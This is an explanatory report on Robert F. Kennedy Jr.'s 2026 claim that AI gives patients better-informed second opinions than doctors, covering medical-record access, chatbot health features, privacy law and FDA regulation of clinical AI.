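# Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2026 remarks on AI second opinions for patients

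## What did Kennedy say about AI second opinions, and where?

On 29 September 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that artificial intelligence can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He was on stage with Vice President JD Vance at the MAHA Summit in Washington, a one-day conference of the political movement Kennedy leads. Six physician organisations responded with a joint statement the next day, and critics were still writing about the remark in mid-October.

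Kennedy heads the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI and decides which medical software counts as a regulated device, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes and pays for much of American medicine. Before taking office he was an environmental lawyer and a well-known critic of vaccines. In an Associated Press report, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, Perrone (2026) traced his national following to Americans who worry about the influence of corporations, including the makers of vaccines, drugs, processed foods and pesticides. The "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement grew out of that following.

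A second opinion is another doctor's view of a diagnosis or treatment. Patients may ask for one before an operation or when a treatment is not working. An AI second opinion comes from a chatbot, a program built on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. The patient types in symptoms, or uploads test results and notes, and asks whether the diagnosis fits. A doctor can do the same before writing a prescription. Perrone noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, already offer health chatbots that can analyse a user's medical records.

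Amy Gleason, who leads the US DOGE Service and advises Kennedy on bringing AI into health care, has a daughter whose case illustrates what enthusiasts hope for. Morgan had lived with a debilitating autoimmune disorder for more than a decade. At 27, she uploaded 16 years of records to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and it gave a different diagnosis from her doctors'. The new diagnosis got her into a sought-after clinical trial. The story comes from *Inside the Trump-Backed Push to Bring AI Doctors into American Medicine*, a press article that the Cicero Institute, a think tank, reposted. This is only one case, and a place in a trial does not prove that the second diagnosis was right. Kennedy went on to describe the same situation, a long record that no busy doctor would read in full.

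### The event

The MAHA Center, a nonprofit run by associates of Kennedy, held the summit at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in Washington. According to National Memo's *MAHA Coup* (2026), a hostile account of the day, the organisers billed it as a meeting of "senior health leaders across technology, business, and government". The MAHA Center's *Agenda & Speakers* (2026) lists a programme starting at 9:00 AM and ending with a "fireside chat" between Vance and Kennedy, scheduled for 5:00 to 5:30 PM, though the organisers warned that times might change.

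The summit was a private event, and the MAHA Center states that it "does not coordinate with any government entity" on planning, sponsorship or any other aspect of it. However, the programme listed the CMS administrator, Mehmet Oz, the acting head of the FDA, Kyle Diamantas, and several HHS staff as speakers or moderators. Attendance was by invitation only, according to Perrone, but the organisers also streamed the day live. Kennedy spoke in an armchair conversation and did not issue a rule or guidance document, so his remarks did not change what any doctor, patient or company may do.

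The summit held two panels on medical AI before Kennedy spoke. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, was on the first, at 12:25 PM. Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's business with government, was on the second, at 2:55 PM. Both companies were among the summit's sponsors.

Kennedy made the second-opinion remark at the September 2026 summit, not at the first one, which took place in the same hotel on 12 November 2025. He and Vance spoke at both. Distrust of experts was already evident at the first summit. Swenson (2025), in *JD Vance on RFK and the MAHA movement*, reported for the Associated Press that Vance praised Kennedy's willingness to question established science and told the audience that many times in history "all the experts were wrong". The sessions that year covered psychedelics, brain implants and anti-ageing therapies, with frequent digs at the medical establishment,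 according to Scientific American's *Psychedelics and Immortality Take Center Stage at MAHA Summit*.

### Why the remark often carries a later date

Kennedy spoke on a Tuesday, and the six physician organisations published their statement on Wednesday 30 September. On Friday 2 October, the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare ran an article by Heather Landi under a headline about the physician backlash. Landi (2026) correctly wrote that Kennedy made the remark "on Tuesday", though readers can easily mistake the article's date for that of the speech. The article also mentioned a report in that week's news from the consultancy McKinsey, which asserted that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care.

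Later coverage gives no sign that Kennedy repeated the claim on or near 2 October. Perrone, writing on 6 October, placed the quotations at "last week's" summit. *Whopper of the Week* (2026), published on 15 October by Defend Public Health, a group of Kennedy's critics, also placed them at the summit, on 29 September. The safest reading is that Kennedy made the claim in one speech and that the later dates are those of reactions to it.

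### A thousand pages and six minutes

Defend Public Health printed the longest quotation of the key passage and linked to the summit's own YouTube recording. In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, a report for the trade magazine Medical Economics, Littrell (2026) paraphrased the same steps and gave the same closing words. Landi's quotation matches too, so the published accounts agree on the central phrase.

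Kennedy said that a patient's medical record may be a thousand pages long, but the patient has only six minutes with a doctor. The doctor is "not going to be able to review it, but AI can". He concluded that AI can give a second opinion much better informed than any doctor's. Defend Public Health's quotation omits some words just before this conclusion, and Kennedy may have said something there that better supports it. In the quotation as printed, he goes straight from AI's ability to review the record to the claim that it would be better informed than any doctor.

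The first part of this holds up arithmetically. A doctor who spent all six minutes on a thousand pages would have about a third of a second for each, and even twenty minutes would allow barely more than a second. No one reads such a file during a visit, whether or not six minutes is a fair figure for an American appointment or a thousand pages is typical (Kennedy said only that a record "may" be that long).

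Kennedy's conclusion is much broader than that, however. He compared an AI that has the whole file with a doctor who has six minutes, but "any doctor in the country" also includes the doctor who has treated the same patient for fifteen years and the specialist who spends an afternoon going through the file, which is roughly what a careful human second opinion involves. To include them, Kennedy would need a separate argument that an AI has taken in more of the research literature than any one person could. That premise is at least plausible, since the companies train their models on thousands of medical papers and professional guidelines, as Perrone reported.

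An AI can review a thousand pages only if someone gives them to it. Kennedy seems to have had this in mind when he told Vance that HHS wants Americans to have their full medical records on their phones and to use AI to make sense of them.

Retellings have altered the remark in two ways. One is to change the tense. Kennedy said that AI "can" give this opinion, and changing that to "could soon" turns a claim about today's chatbots, which anyone can test, into a forecast. The other is to replace information with advice. According to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Says That Artificial Intelligence Can Help* (2026), Kennedy said that AI can offer "better medical advice than doctors". His quoted words were "better informed", which is a smaller claim, because a junior doctor who has read a patient's whole file is better informed about the patient than a consultant who has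 not, but may still give worse advice.

Defend Public Health's headline says Kennedy wants people to see a chatbot instead of their doctor. Nothing in the passage the group quotes goes that far, and a second opinion presupposes a first. Critics could fairly reply that a patient who believes the chatbot is better informed than any doctor has little reason to side with the doctor when the two disagree.

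### "Medical tyranny"

Kennedy also made a political argument for AI, saying it has the capability "to free us from medical tyranny" because it lets people "fact check their own medical advice". He added that Americans would never again be "dominated by public officials who tell us: 'Trust the experts'".

This fits poorly with the argument about the record. In that argument, the doctor is short of time rather than tyrannical, and the remedy is something that reads faster. Health agencies don't base recommendations for the whole population on any one patient's file, so an AI that has read a patient's thousand pages is not, for that reason, better placed to tell the patient that the agency is wrong. It would have to judge the evidence behind the recommendation independently of the experts who wrote it up. Kennedy offered the two ideas as parts of one case for AI, but a person could accept either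 and reject the other.

It is also odd for Kennedy to say this, because he is the most senior health official in the United States and now oversees HHS's advice. Patients who use a chatbot to check what officials tell them would be checking his own department's advice.

HHS spokesperson Emily Hilliard later described Kennedy's position in milder terms. She told Perrone that he wants Americans to have more control of their health data and to use AI to "understand it, interrogate it, compare it with the evidence", so that they can make better decisions "with their doctors". She added that the technology would help doctors work faster and leave them more time for patients. Her statement did not repeat Kennedy's onstage ranking of AI above doctors or his reference to tyranny.

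### What Sam Altman is supposed to have said

Kennedy also told the audience about a recent meeting with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Kennedy, Altman said AI's medical advice had become so good that it was malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe "without at least checking AI".

Littrell and Defend Public Health both attribute these words to Altman on Kennedy's authority, and neither reports a confirmation from Altman or OpenAI. In Littrell's account Altman said that it *would now be* malpractice, and in Defend Public Health's that it *should be*, but both accounts put the verb outside the quotation marks. Malpractice is a legal term for care that falls below what a reasonably competent doctor would do in the circumstances. Littrell's version is therefore a claim about current law, which a court could find false, while Defend Public Health's is an opinion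 about what the law ought to become, which the chief executive of a company that sells the product has an obvious interest in holding.

The nearest thing to corroboration came from Millon, an OpenAI executive, on the afternoon panel in the same building about two hours earlier. "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today," Millon told attendees, according to Littrell. That is very close to what Kennedy said Altman had said in private, which makes the anecdote easier to believe. It does not establish what Altman said, or whether Altman meant it as a legal claim or as a boast about the product. Kennedy presented the line to the audience as a measure of how good the technology has become.

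### Five different claims

The remarks contain at least five claims. Both admirers and critics of the speech tend to treat them as one, but evidence that would support one claim can be irrelevant to another.

The narrowest claim is that AI holds more information than a doctor does, about the patient or about medicine. One could test it by giving a system a long record, checking whether it finds what is in there, including the one abnormal result on page 640, and comparing it with doctors working under realistic time limits. This is the claim that Kennedy's argument supports, at least for the doctor with six minutes.

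The claim that AI's advice is better is a further one, and it has to be tested by whether the diagnosis or treatment is right, because a system can read everything and still weigh it badly. Researchers have mostly tested this with written cases, which are prepared descriptions of a patient, like questions in a medical exam. Such studies can show how well an AI reasons once somebody has collected and set out the relevant facts.

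Kennedy was speaking to patients, though, and patients do not arrive with a prepared case. His hope that people will "fact check" their own care assumes that they will tell a chatbot what matters, notice when an answer is poor, and know what to do if it contradicts their doctor. Only studies of ordinary people using chatbots can show whether they can do this. An AI could outperform doctors on written cases and still not help patients who ask it the wrong questions.

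The claim that doctors must consult AI, which Altman made if Kennedy reported him correctly, is different because it concerns a duty. It depends on AI's accuracy, but also on malpractice law, what other doctors do, and who is responsible for the harm when a doctor follows a chatbot's wrong advice. Consulting AI might be worth requiring even if AI is worse than doctors overall, because it could be an inexpensive way to catch an occasional error.

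The line about tyranny rests on a final expectation, that AI will contradict officials and free people from having to trust experts. That prediction could be wrong even if everything else Kennedy said were true. A chatbot that was better informed than any doctor, gave better advice, and was easy for patients to use might still give the same answer as the experts on a disputed question, based on the evidence.

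## How would patients get their full medical record into an AI?

Kennedy began his argument at the summit with a thousand-page medical record. His plan assumes that patients have their full record on a phone, but few do. An article reposted by the Cicero Institute described the records that Morgan Gleason uploaded to ChatGPT as "meticulously kept". Anyone can upload files the same way, but HHS wants the process to work for people who have not spent years filing their own paperwork.

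### From the hospital to the phone

Patients already have a legal right to a copy of nearly everything that hospitals, clinics and insurers hold about them, generally within 30 days. This right comes from a rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law. The best-known exception is a therapist's separate notes of counselling sessions. For years the copy often came on paper or a disc, which apps could do little with.

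The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices that unreasonably interfere with access to electronic health information. Exceptions include cases where releasing the information would endanger someone. Software companies and networks can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals can lose some Medicare money. Developers can also lose federal certification, according to a report in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. That is a serious threat because hospitals need certified software to earn their full Medicare payments.

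Certified software must also include a standard interface called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR breaks a record into small items of fixed types, such as a prescription, an allergy or a test result. An app can request all of a patient's test results since 2020 from a hospital's server and get them in the same layout from any hospital. The items carry codes from shared dictionaries. CMS's *Interoperability Framework* names LOINC for laboratory tests, RxNorm for medicines and SNOMED for conditions. With these codes, an app can match a cholesterol test from Ohio with one from Texas.

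Patients have a right to almost their whole record, but the interface only has to carry the kinds of data on a federal list, which may leave out old scans and faxed letters. CMS asks networks to send such documents as attachments, and software must first turn the page images into text.

The server has to verify who is asking before it releases any records. Usually the patient logs in to the hospital's website, called a "patient portal", and approves the app, then repeats this for every other hospital. The newer method requires only one identity check. A company such as CLEAR, which also operates at American airports, compares a selfie with a government ID, and a network then searches many hospitals at once for that person's records. TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, is the federal framework for linking such networks. The United States has no national patient number,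 so the networks match people by name, date of birth, address and similar details.

The app then stores the items or fetches them when needed, and passes them to the language model as text along with the patient's question.

### The pledge of July 2025

Most of these systems existed before Kennedy took office, but they worked unevenly. The first Trump administration made a similar proposal in 2018 that never fully came about, according to Nashua Telegraph's *What we know about a new health data tracking system* (2025). CMS tried again at a White House event on 30 July 2025. More than 60 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI, pledged to deliver results in the first quarter of 2026, according to CMS's *White House, Tech Leaders Commit to Create Patient-Centric Healthcare Ecosystem* (2025).

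Twenty-one networks pledged to meet CMS's data-sharing criteria and become "CMS Aligned Networks". Seven makers of medical record software agreed to open their systems to those networks, 11 health systems or providers agreed to support patients in using the tools, and 30 companies promised apps, some with conversational AI for checking symptoms. CMS promised a national directory of providers, a library of approved apps on Medicare.gov, and Medicare claims data through the aligned networks as early as the first quarter of 2026. Kennedy said at the time that the government was "tearing down digital walls".

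All of this is voluntary. On its programme page, *Health Technology Ecosystem*, CMS describes the effort as "a movement, not a mandate". Amy Gleason, Morgan's mother, who leads it, defended this approach to Fierce Healthcare in January 2026, saying that regulation is slower and that regulators can "raise the floor" afterwards. The weakness is that a hospital can ignore the pledge without breaking any new rule, though the ban on information blocking still applies.

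In the same interview, Gleason said the networks "aren't quite all there yet" and patients might not get all their records right away. She was aiming for 31 March. Oracle Health (2026), a large maker of record software, announced on 20 April that it had become an aligned network. Earlier that month, eHealth Exchange, a network that works with 57 regional and state exchanges, had demonstrated a live request from a patient at a CMS event, but it described this as a step towards aligned status. In *Taking It One Step at a Time*, it listed patient matching and access to complete data among the areas it was still working on. In *Join the Blue Button team July 14 -16* (2026), CMS invited developers to test patient requests in its own claims service in mid-July. That could mean the service was late, though teams also test new versions of working services.

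HHS gave a much more optimistic account at the programme's first anniversary on 27 July 2026, by which time it had collected more than 800 pledges. Chris Klomp, the department's chief counselor, said that 60% of Americans could now get their records through an app of their choice, up from 5% a year earlier, and that HHS expected 80% by October. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands health tech initiative* (2026) noted that he did not explain these estimates. The 5% figure seems low given that certified record systems had to offer patients FHIR access from the end of 2022, so HHS was presumably counting something narrower. The figures also don't show how many people can get their complete records.

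The public tools have had problems too. The provider directory reportedly exposed some doctors' Social Security numbers, and CMS officials worried about how some apps in the library track users on the web. Gleason had said listed apps would have to follow a privacy code from the CARIN Alliance, an industry group, or get a separate certification. HHS had only just set up a "ditch the disk" working group for diagnostic images, without specifying what it should produce.

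Gleason called adoption the job for the second year. Older patients may need persuading. In a survey by the health research group KFF, only 31% of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to access their records and give personalised advice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption* (2026). CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* (2026) reported that officials and technology executives have spent a year planning how to win people over, partly in a government-run chat room.

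### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health to a limited group in January 2026. The company b.well connects it to hospitals (b.well, 2026). OpenAI began opening the feature to all US adults, including those on the free plan, on 23 July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). To link their records, users search for a provider, sign in to its portal and consent. They can also connect Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. ChatGPT can then compare a new result with older ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment, or send an update unprompted when new records arrive. It cannot alter the hospital's records.

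OpenAI states on its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But at the summit, OpenAI's Felipe Millon called it malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI, and a second opinion on a diagnosis seems hard to separate from diagnosis itself. The disclaimer may also have a legal purpose, since a program's intended use affects whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

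Anthropic announced its own version in January 2026 for paying US subscribers to its chatbot Claude. They can connect Apple Health, Android Health Connect, Function and HealthEx, a service that gathers patients' records. HealthEx reaches more than 50,000 provider organisations, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* lists people preparing for second opinions among the intended users, and also states that Claude is not designed to provide medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations.

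The tutorial sets out the steps. The user passes a CLEAR identity check and authorises access for up to a year. HealthEx then shows the health systems where it has found records, and the user logs in to each portal in turn, or skips it. Users can search for missing providers and add them. Gathering the records takes 10 to 30 minutes. (HealthEx's executives had told Fierce Healthcare that they were aiming for a service without multiple portal logins.)

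Anthropic says that Claude pulls only the data it needs for a specific question and opens the full record only when it is relevant. This is good for privacy, but it is not quite what Kennedy described. He argued that AI could review all thousand pages, and a system that requests only recent test results and a medication list may miss the relevant page.

The companies also differ in how they handle the data. OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects a source, but anything already quoted in a chat stays until the user deletes the chat. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using connected records to answer. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. Anthropic says it never trains its models on chats that use HealthEx. OpenAI made a similar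 promise in July but has since narrowed it.

### One patient, three hospitals

Suppose Ruth, a 61-year-old in Ohio, has been tired for months and wants a chatbot to check her doctor's explanation. A university hospital treats her heart condition, a county hospital scanned her head after a fall last winter, and a hospital in Florida removed a tumour in 2011, when she had a different surname and address.

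Ruth passes the identity check, and the service finds the two Ohio hospitals. It misses the Florida one because the old name and address do not match. She can add it by hand if she thinks of it, but she never had a login for its portal, so she skips it. ChatGPT might also not support one of her hospitals, in which case she can only ask OpenAI to add it.

The university hospital returns lists of results and prescriptions. The county hospital sends the written report of the head scan but not the images. Even if Ruth set up a login for the Florida portal, the 2011 pathology report might be a scanned page, which a search for coded laboratory results would not find.

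Some of the record that reaches the AI is wrong or incomplete. Her medication list still includes a tablet she stopped taking in spring, which OpenAI warns users can happen. The list also omits the painkillers she buys at the supermarket, because no doctor recorded them. In *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (2026), Davis Austria, a former emergency and critical care nurse, describes learning to ask about such gaps.

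Ruth may create another gap by withholding her psychiatric history. HealthEx lets patients at many hospitals choose which kinds of data to share, but leaving out that history would also hide her antidepressant, which might be making her tired. ChatGPT offers no easy way to share a hospital's cholesterol results without its psychiatric notes, according to Austria, so there she would have to choose between her privacy and a fuller answer.

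She gets a fluent reply based on the records from one hospital and part of those from a second. It looks the same as a reply based on all three hospitals, since ChatGPT does not show which records it used. Austria proposes that every such answer carry a "record coverage statement" listing the systems and dates searched and the categories the patient excluded. This seems sensible and easy to provide, though the statement could not list records that nobody knows exist.

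None of this makes the chatbot worse informed than Ruth's doctor, who may see only the university hospital's file and has six minutes to read it. Either one can ask whether she has ever had an operation, but the answer then comes from Ruth rather than from the record. OpenAI says it trains its models to request missing context.

### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA applies to particular organisations rather than to medical information itself. It covers insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. Before a hospital sends records to an outside contractor, it must sign an agreement that extends HIPAA's duties to the contractor, according to the scholarly article *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability*.

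A consumer chatbot works for the patient, so there is usually no such agreement. OpenAI does not offer one for Health in ChatGPT, though it sells hospitals separate products that support HIPAA compliance. When Ruth connects her records, HIPAA still covers the university hospital's copy but not OpenAI's. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned in January that the company would be "only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and could change its terms at any time, according to EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026).

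In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that use them, "regardless of the model-training setting". Its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, limits that promise to the synced data. Conversations that reference the data "may be used to improve our models", though users can switch this off. A conversation about a biopsy is likely to include the result, so the change could let OpenAI train on medical details that the July promise protected. OpenAI still says that it does not sell users' data or target ads based on the synced records.

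Geoghegan's warning was slightly too strong, because other laws do apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2023 the telemedicine company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after sharing customers' health information with advertising platforms despite promising not to. In 2024 the commission updated its data-breach rule to address health apps outside HIPAA. Washington state requires consent to collect health data and separate consent to share it, and lets consumers sue. Nevada also has a health-data law, and OpenAI acknowledges that both states' laws may cover some of the data its users provide.

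This still leaves most Americans with weaker protection for the app's copy of their record than for the hospital's. Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act would extend privacy protections to consumer health apps. A Senate committee advanced the bill on 30 July 2026.

### The surveillance objection

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Kennedy's own side of politics. In June 2025 he told Congress that he wanted every American to use a wearable health monitor within four years. His supporters split over the idea, and some had expected it all along, according to *RFK Jr. Wants Wearables for Every American. Color Me Unsurprised*, in the newsletter firsthandmedia. A month later The New American, a right-wing magazine, warned in *Trump Unveils "Digital Health Ecosystem" Built by Corporate and Federal Power* that patients would be "traceable across the system", from symptom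 to claim. After the 2026 summit the magazine published *MAHA Goes Digital* (Kyrylenko, 2026), with a headline about Kennedy's "Algorithmic Medical State".

Mainstream critics share the worry. Brookings' *Assessing privacy risks in the White House’s private health tracking system* (2025) warned that insurers could, for example, raise premiums for patients who seem to skip their medicines, and that prosecutors could use app logs against someone who travelled for an abortion.

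CMS states on its programme page that nothing in the effort overrides HIPAA or other privacy law, which is the nearest thing to an official answer. The programme's defenders could add that the patient starts the transfer and that the data go to an app rather than to the federal government. These points reasonably answer the claim that the apps are themselves a federal database. They do less to address the fear that others will want the records once they are easy to find and link, and HIPAA does not protect the copy in the app.

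Kennedy has made that fear harder to dismiss. KFF Health News' *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* reports that, in a separate effort, he is seeking federal access to most Americans' records through state health information exchanges. He wants them partly to look for a link between vaccines and autism, which decades of research have not found. Exchange leaders pitched a system that would give HHS data from 90% of the population's records by 2028. Maryland's exchange declined to share more data for vaccine research, while Nebraska's received contracts worth $13.6 million and said its work was a proof of concept not specific to autism. HHS spokesperson Emily Hilliard said that Americans "deserve robust systems to monitor the drivers of chronic illness", but she did not answer questions about who could see the data or how the department was protecting patients' privacy.

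## Does HHS policy support AI that diagnoses or prescribes?

HHS policy partly supports AI that diagnoses or prescribes. The FDA has made it easier to sell software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, and CMS has begun paying companies that use AI to manage chronic illness. But none of the department's main policies treats a chatbot as a source of second opinions for patients, and the AI systems that issue prescriptions in Utah operate with the state's permission rather than the federal government's.

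### From AI nurses to a department strategy

Kennedy was praising medical AI long before the summit. In March 2025, *RFK Says AI Nurses Are 'As Good as Any Doctor'* (Johnivan, 2025) noted that the Associated Press had recently quoted him as saying so, particularly about rural health care. At the summit he went further, claiming that AI was better informed than any doctor in the country. The earlier claim is easier to defend in practice, because the alternative for rural patients may be a long drive or no appointment at all, and an AI nurse could be worse than a doctor and still be better than nobody. Human nurses still objected, arguing that software cannot pick up the body language, facial expressions and smells that can point to an illness.

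HHS was more cautious in the 20-page AI strategy it published on 4 December 2025. The department called the plan a "first step" and focused largely on making its own work more efficient (Swenson, 2025, *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. turns to AI to make America healthy again*). It had already given every employee ChatGPT and wanted a "try-first" culture. The plan's five parts cover risk management, shared AI tools, use by staff, standards for AI in research, and AI in public health and patient care. HHS counted 271 active or planned uses of AI in the 2024 financial year and projected a 70% rise in 2025, to about 460. The count covers the department's own projects, some of them only planned, so it doesn't measure how often AI advises patients.

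In one passage, HHS wrote that its divisions were already promoting AI that reads patients' medical records in real time to give them "personalized, context-aware health guidance." That is more or less the argument Kennedy made about the thousand-page record in his speech ten months later. But "guidance" is vague. It could mean explaining a cholesterol result or telling a patient that her cardiologist is wrong, and the second would need much stronger evidence.

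Outside experts told Swenson they liked HHS's ambition more than the details. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, doubted that HHS would keep its promise of "gold standard science" under Kennedy. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the department had promised stronger risk management without explaining how it would work.

### When software counts as a medical device

Whether a company may sell a piece of software depends largely on whether the FDA treats it as a medical device, not on a strategy. Many devices need the agency's clearance or approval before they reach the market.

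The test is what the maker intends the software to do. Software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device unless an exception applies. Congress created one such exception in the 21st Century Cures Act, the same 2016 law that prohibits information blocking. It covers "clinical decision support", meaning software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

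1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from a laboratory instrument or sensor, or patterns of repeated readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

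The first condition excludes software that analyses medical images or patterns, and both terms are broad. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. Software can analyse a radiologist's written report and still meet the condition, but not the scan itself. A phone photo of a rash also becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A program for doctors could therefore read a thousand pages of typed notes without being a device, but it would become one if it also analysed the patient's X-ray.

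The FDA has regulated scan-analysing AI products as devices for many years. In that sense, federal policy has long allowed software that helps to diagnose. The newer question is how to handle chatbots and other programs that read text and reason about it.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Software normally fails that condition if it gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, on the theory that a single answer directs the doctor's decision rather than supporting it. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

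One of the FDA's examples is a program that takes a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and gives a doctor a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. The doctor still has to review and finalise it. Another program might recommend a particular antibiotic. HHS policy has moved towards AI that diagnoses, since a company can now sell such a tool to doctors without first proving to the FDA that it works. However, the National Law Review pointed out that the agency did not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one.

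The leniency can cover software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours. The FDA worries about "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, which gets worse when they are in a hurry. It does not accept that a doctor facing an urgent decision has time to check the software's reasoning.

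This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's case for AI, which started from a doctor who has only six minutes and cannot read the record. The exemption relies on the doctor having enough time to examine why the software recommends what it does. Most six-minute appointments are not emergencies, so the FDA's rule on urgent decisions would not usually apply. But a doctor who is too busy to read the record may well be too busy to check an AI's account of it, in which case the safeguard would do little in practice.

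The FDA revised its guidance on "general wellness" products at the same time. Low-risk, non-invasive devices that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or variations in heart rate can now count as wellness products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*. The change fits Kennedy's wish for every American to use a wearable monitor, but it only loosens the rules on taking measurements. A product that uses those measurements to diagnose disease is still regulated as a medical device.

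### Which side of the line is a patient's second opinion on?

Ruth, the Ohio patient, wants to know whether her doctor has correctly explained her tiredness. If her doctor put the question to a program built for doctors, the program could qualify for the exemption if it cited its sources and gave its reasons. A program built for patients that gave Ruth the same answer fails the third condition, because she is not a health professional. The FDA wrote that software functions making recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is a program that works out a diabetic patient's insulin dose.

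Under the FDA's interpretation, a product whose stated purpose was to give patients second opinions on their diagnoses would be a medical device. The law regulates software for doctors less strictly because doctors can spot a bad recommendation. Kennedy hopes patients will use AI to catch their doctors' mistakes, but Congress did not exempt software for that use.

Patients nevertheless get such answers every day from chatbots that the FDA has not reviewed. One reason is that the definition depends on intended use, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state that their health features are not for diagnosis. Millon's remark at the summit about malpractice makes OpenAI's disclaimer less convincing.

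The FDA can also choose not to enforce its rules where it considers the risk low, and other FDA policies spell out when it will do so for patients' apps. One of the most important, the policy on device software functions, is on the agency's list of guidance to work on in fiscal 2026.

Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner in January, was blunter, telling Fox News that if a product like ChatGPT or Google is "simply providing information", "we're not going to outrun that lion". According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), the agency would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. A television interview does not bind the FDA, and Kyle Diamantas has since served as acting commissioner. Still, Makary's remark probably explains current practice better than the formal definition does.

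His distinction doesn't settle Ruth's case, though. A chatbot can tell her that an underactive thyroid can cause tiredness, which is information found in any medical encyclopedia, and then say in the next sentence that her own results point to a thyroid problem her doctor missed. The second statement is a judgement about one patient, and that kind of judgement is what makes a second opinion worth having.

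In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in a regulated way. So when Kennedy ranked AI above every doctor in the country, he was praising products that his own regulator had not tested for that job, though this does not prove that the chatbots are bad at medicine.

### The FDA's plans for chatbots

The FDA (2026) opened a public discussion of generative AI on 18 August, six weeks before the summit. On its page for the paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stressed that the document is not guidance and does not propose any policy change.

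The paper sorts software by how much it does on its own and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. A program that explains what a blood test measures would score low on both, while one that changes a heart patient's medication by itself would score high. An AI second opinion falls somewhere in between on autonomy, since the patient still has to act on it, but the harm from a wrong one could range from a wasted appointment to an untreated cancer.

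The FDA also suggested that software for patients may need tighter controls than software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of Kennedy's claim that AI frees people by letting them fact-check medical advice. The two are compatible only if patients also get help checking the AI.

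The agency is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing whether a system is good enough, with extensive benchmark tests followed by trials in real clinics. Stephanie Carlton, CMS's deputy administrator and chief clinical AI officer, compared the first stage to a medical degree and the second to a residency, American doctors' supervised hospital training. She was speaking at an industry event on 9 September, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* (2026). The comparison is useful because a new graduate can be very well informed and still not be allowed to treat patients alone.

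The FDA would judge the finished medical product, not the general-purpose model underneath it. A company that built a diagnostic app on someone else's model would therefore have to show that the app worked, and would need a way to detect when the supplier updated the model. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored the product closely afterwards. Patients would get products sooner, but some of the evidence about harm would come from patients already using them.

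Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the biggest gap is that the FDA did not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. It also concludes that the agency does not plan a separate standard of evidence for them. But at the September event, Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, said he was "absolutely confident" that the standard would change, because the present one is a poor fit.

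None of this will be quick. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later, as Covington noted. This time patients, doctors and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

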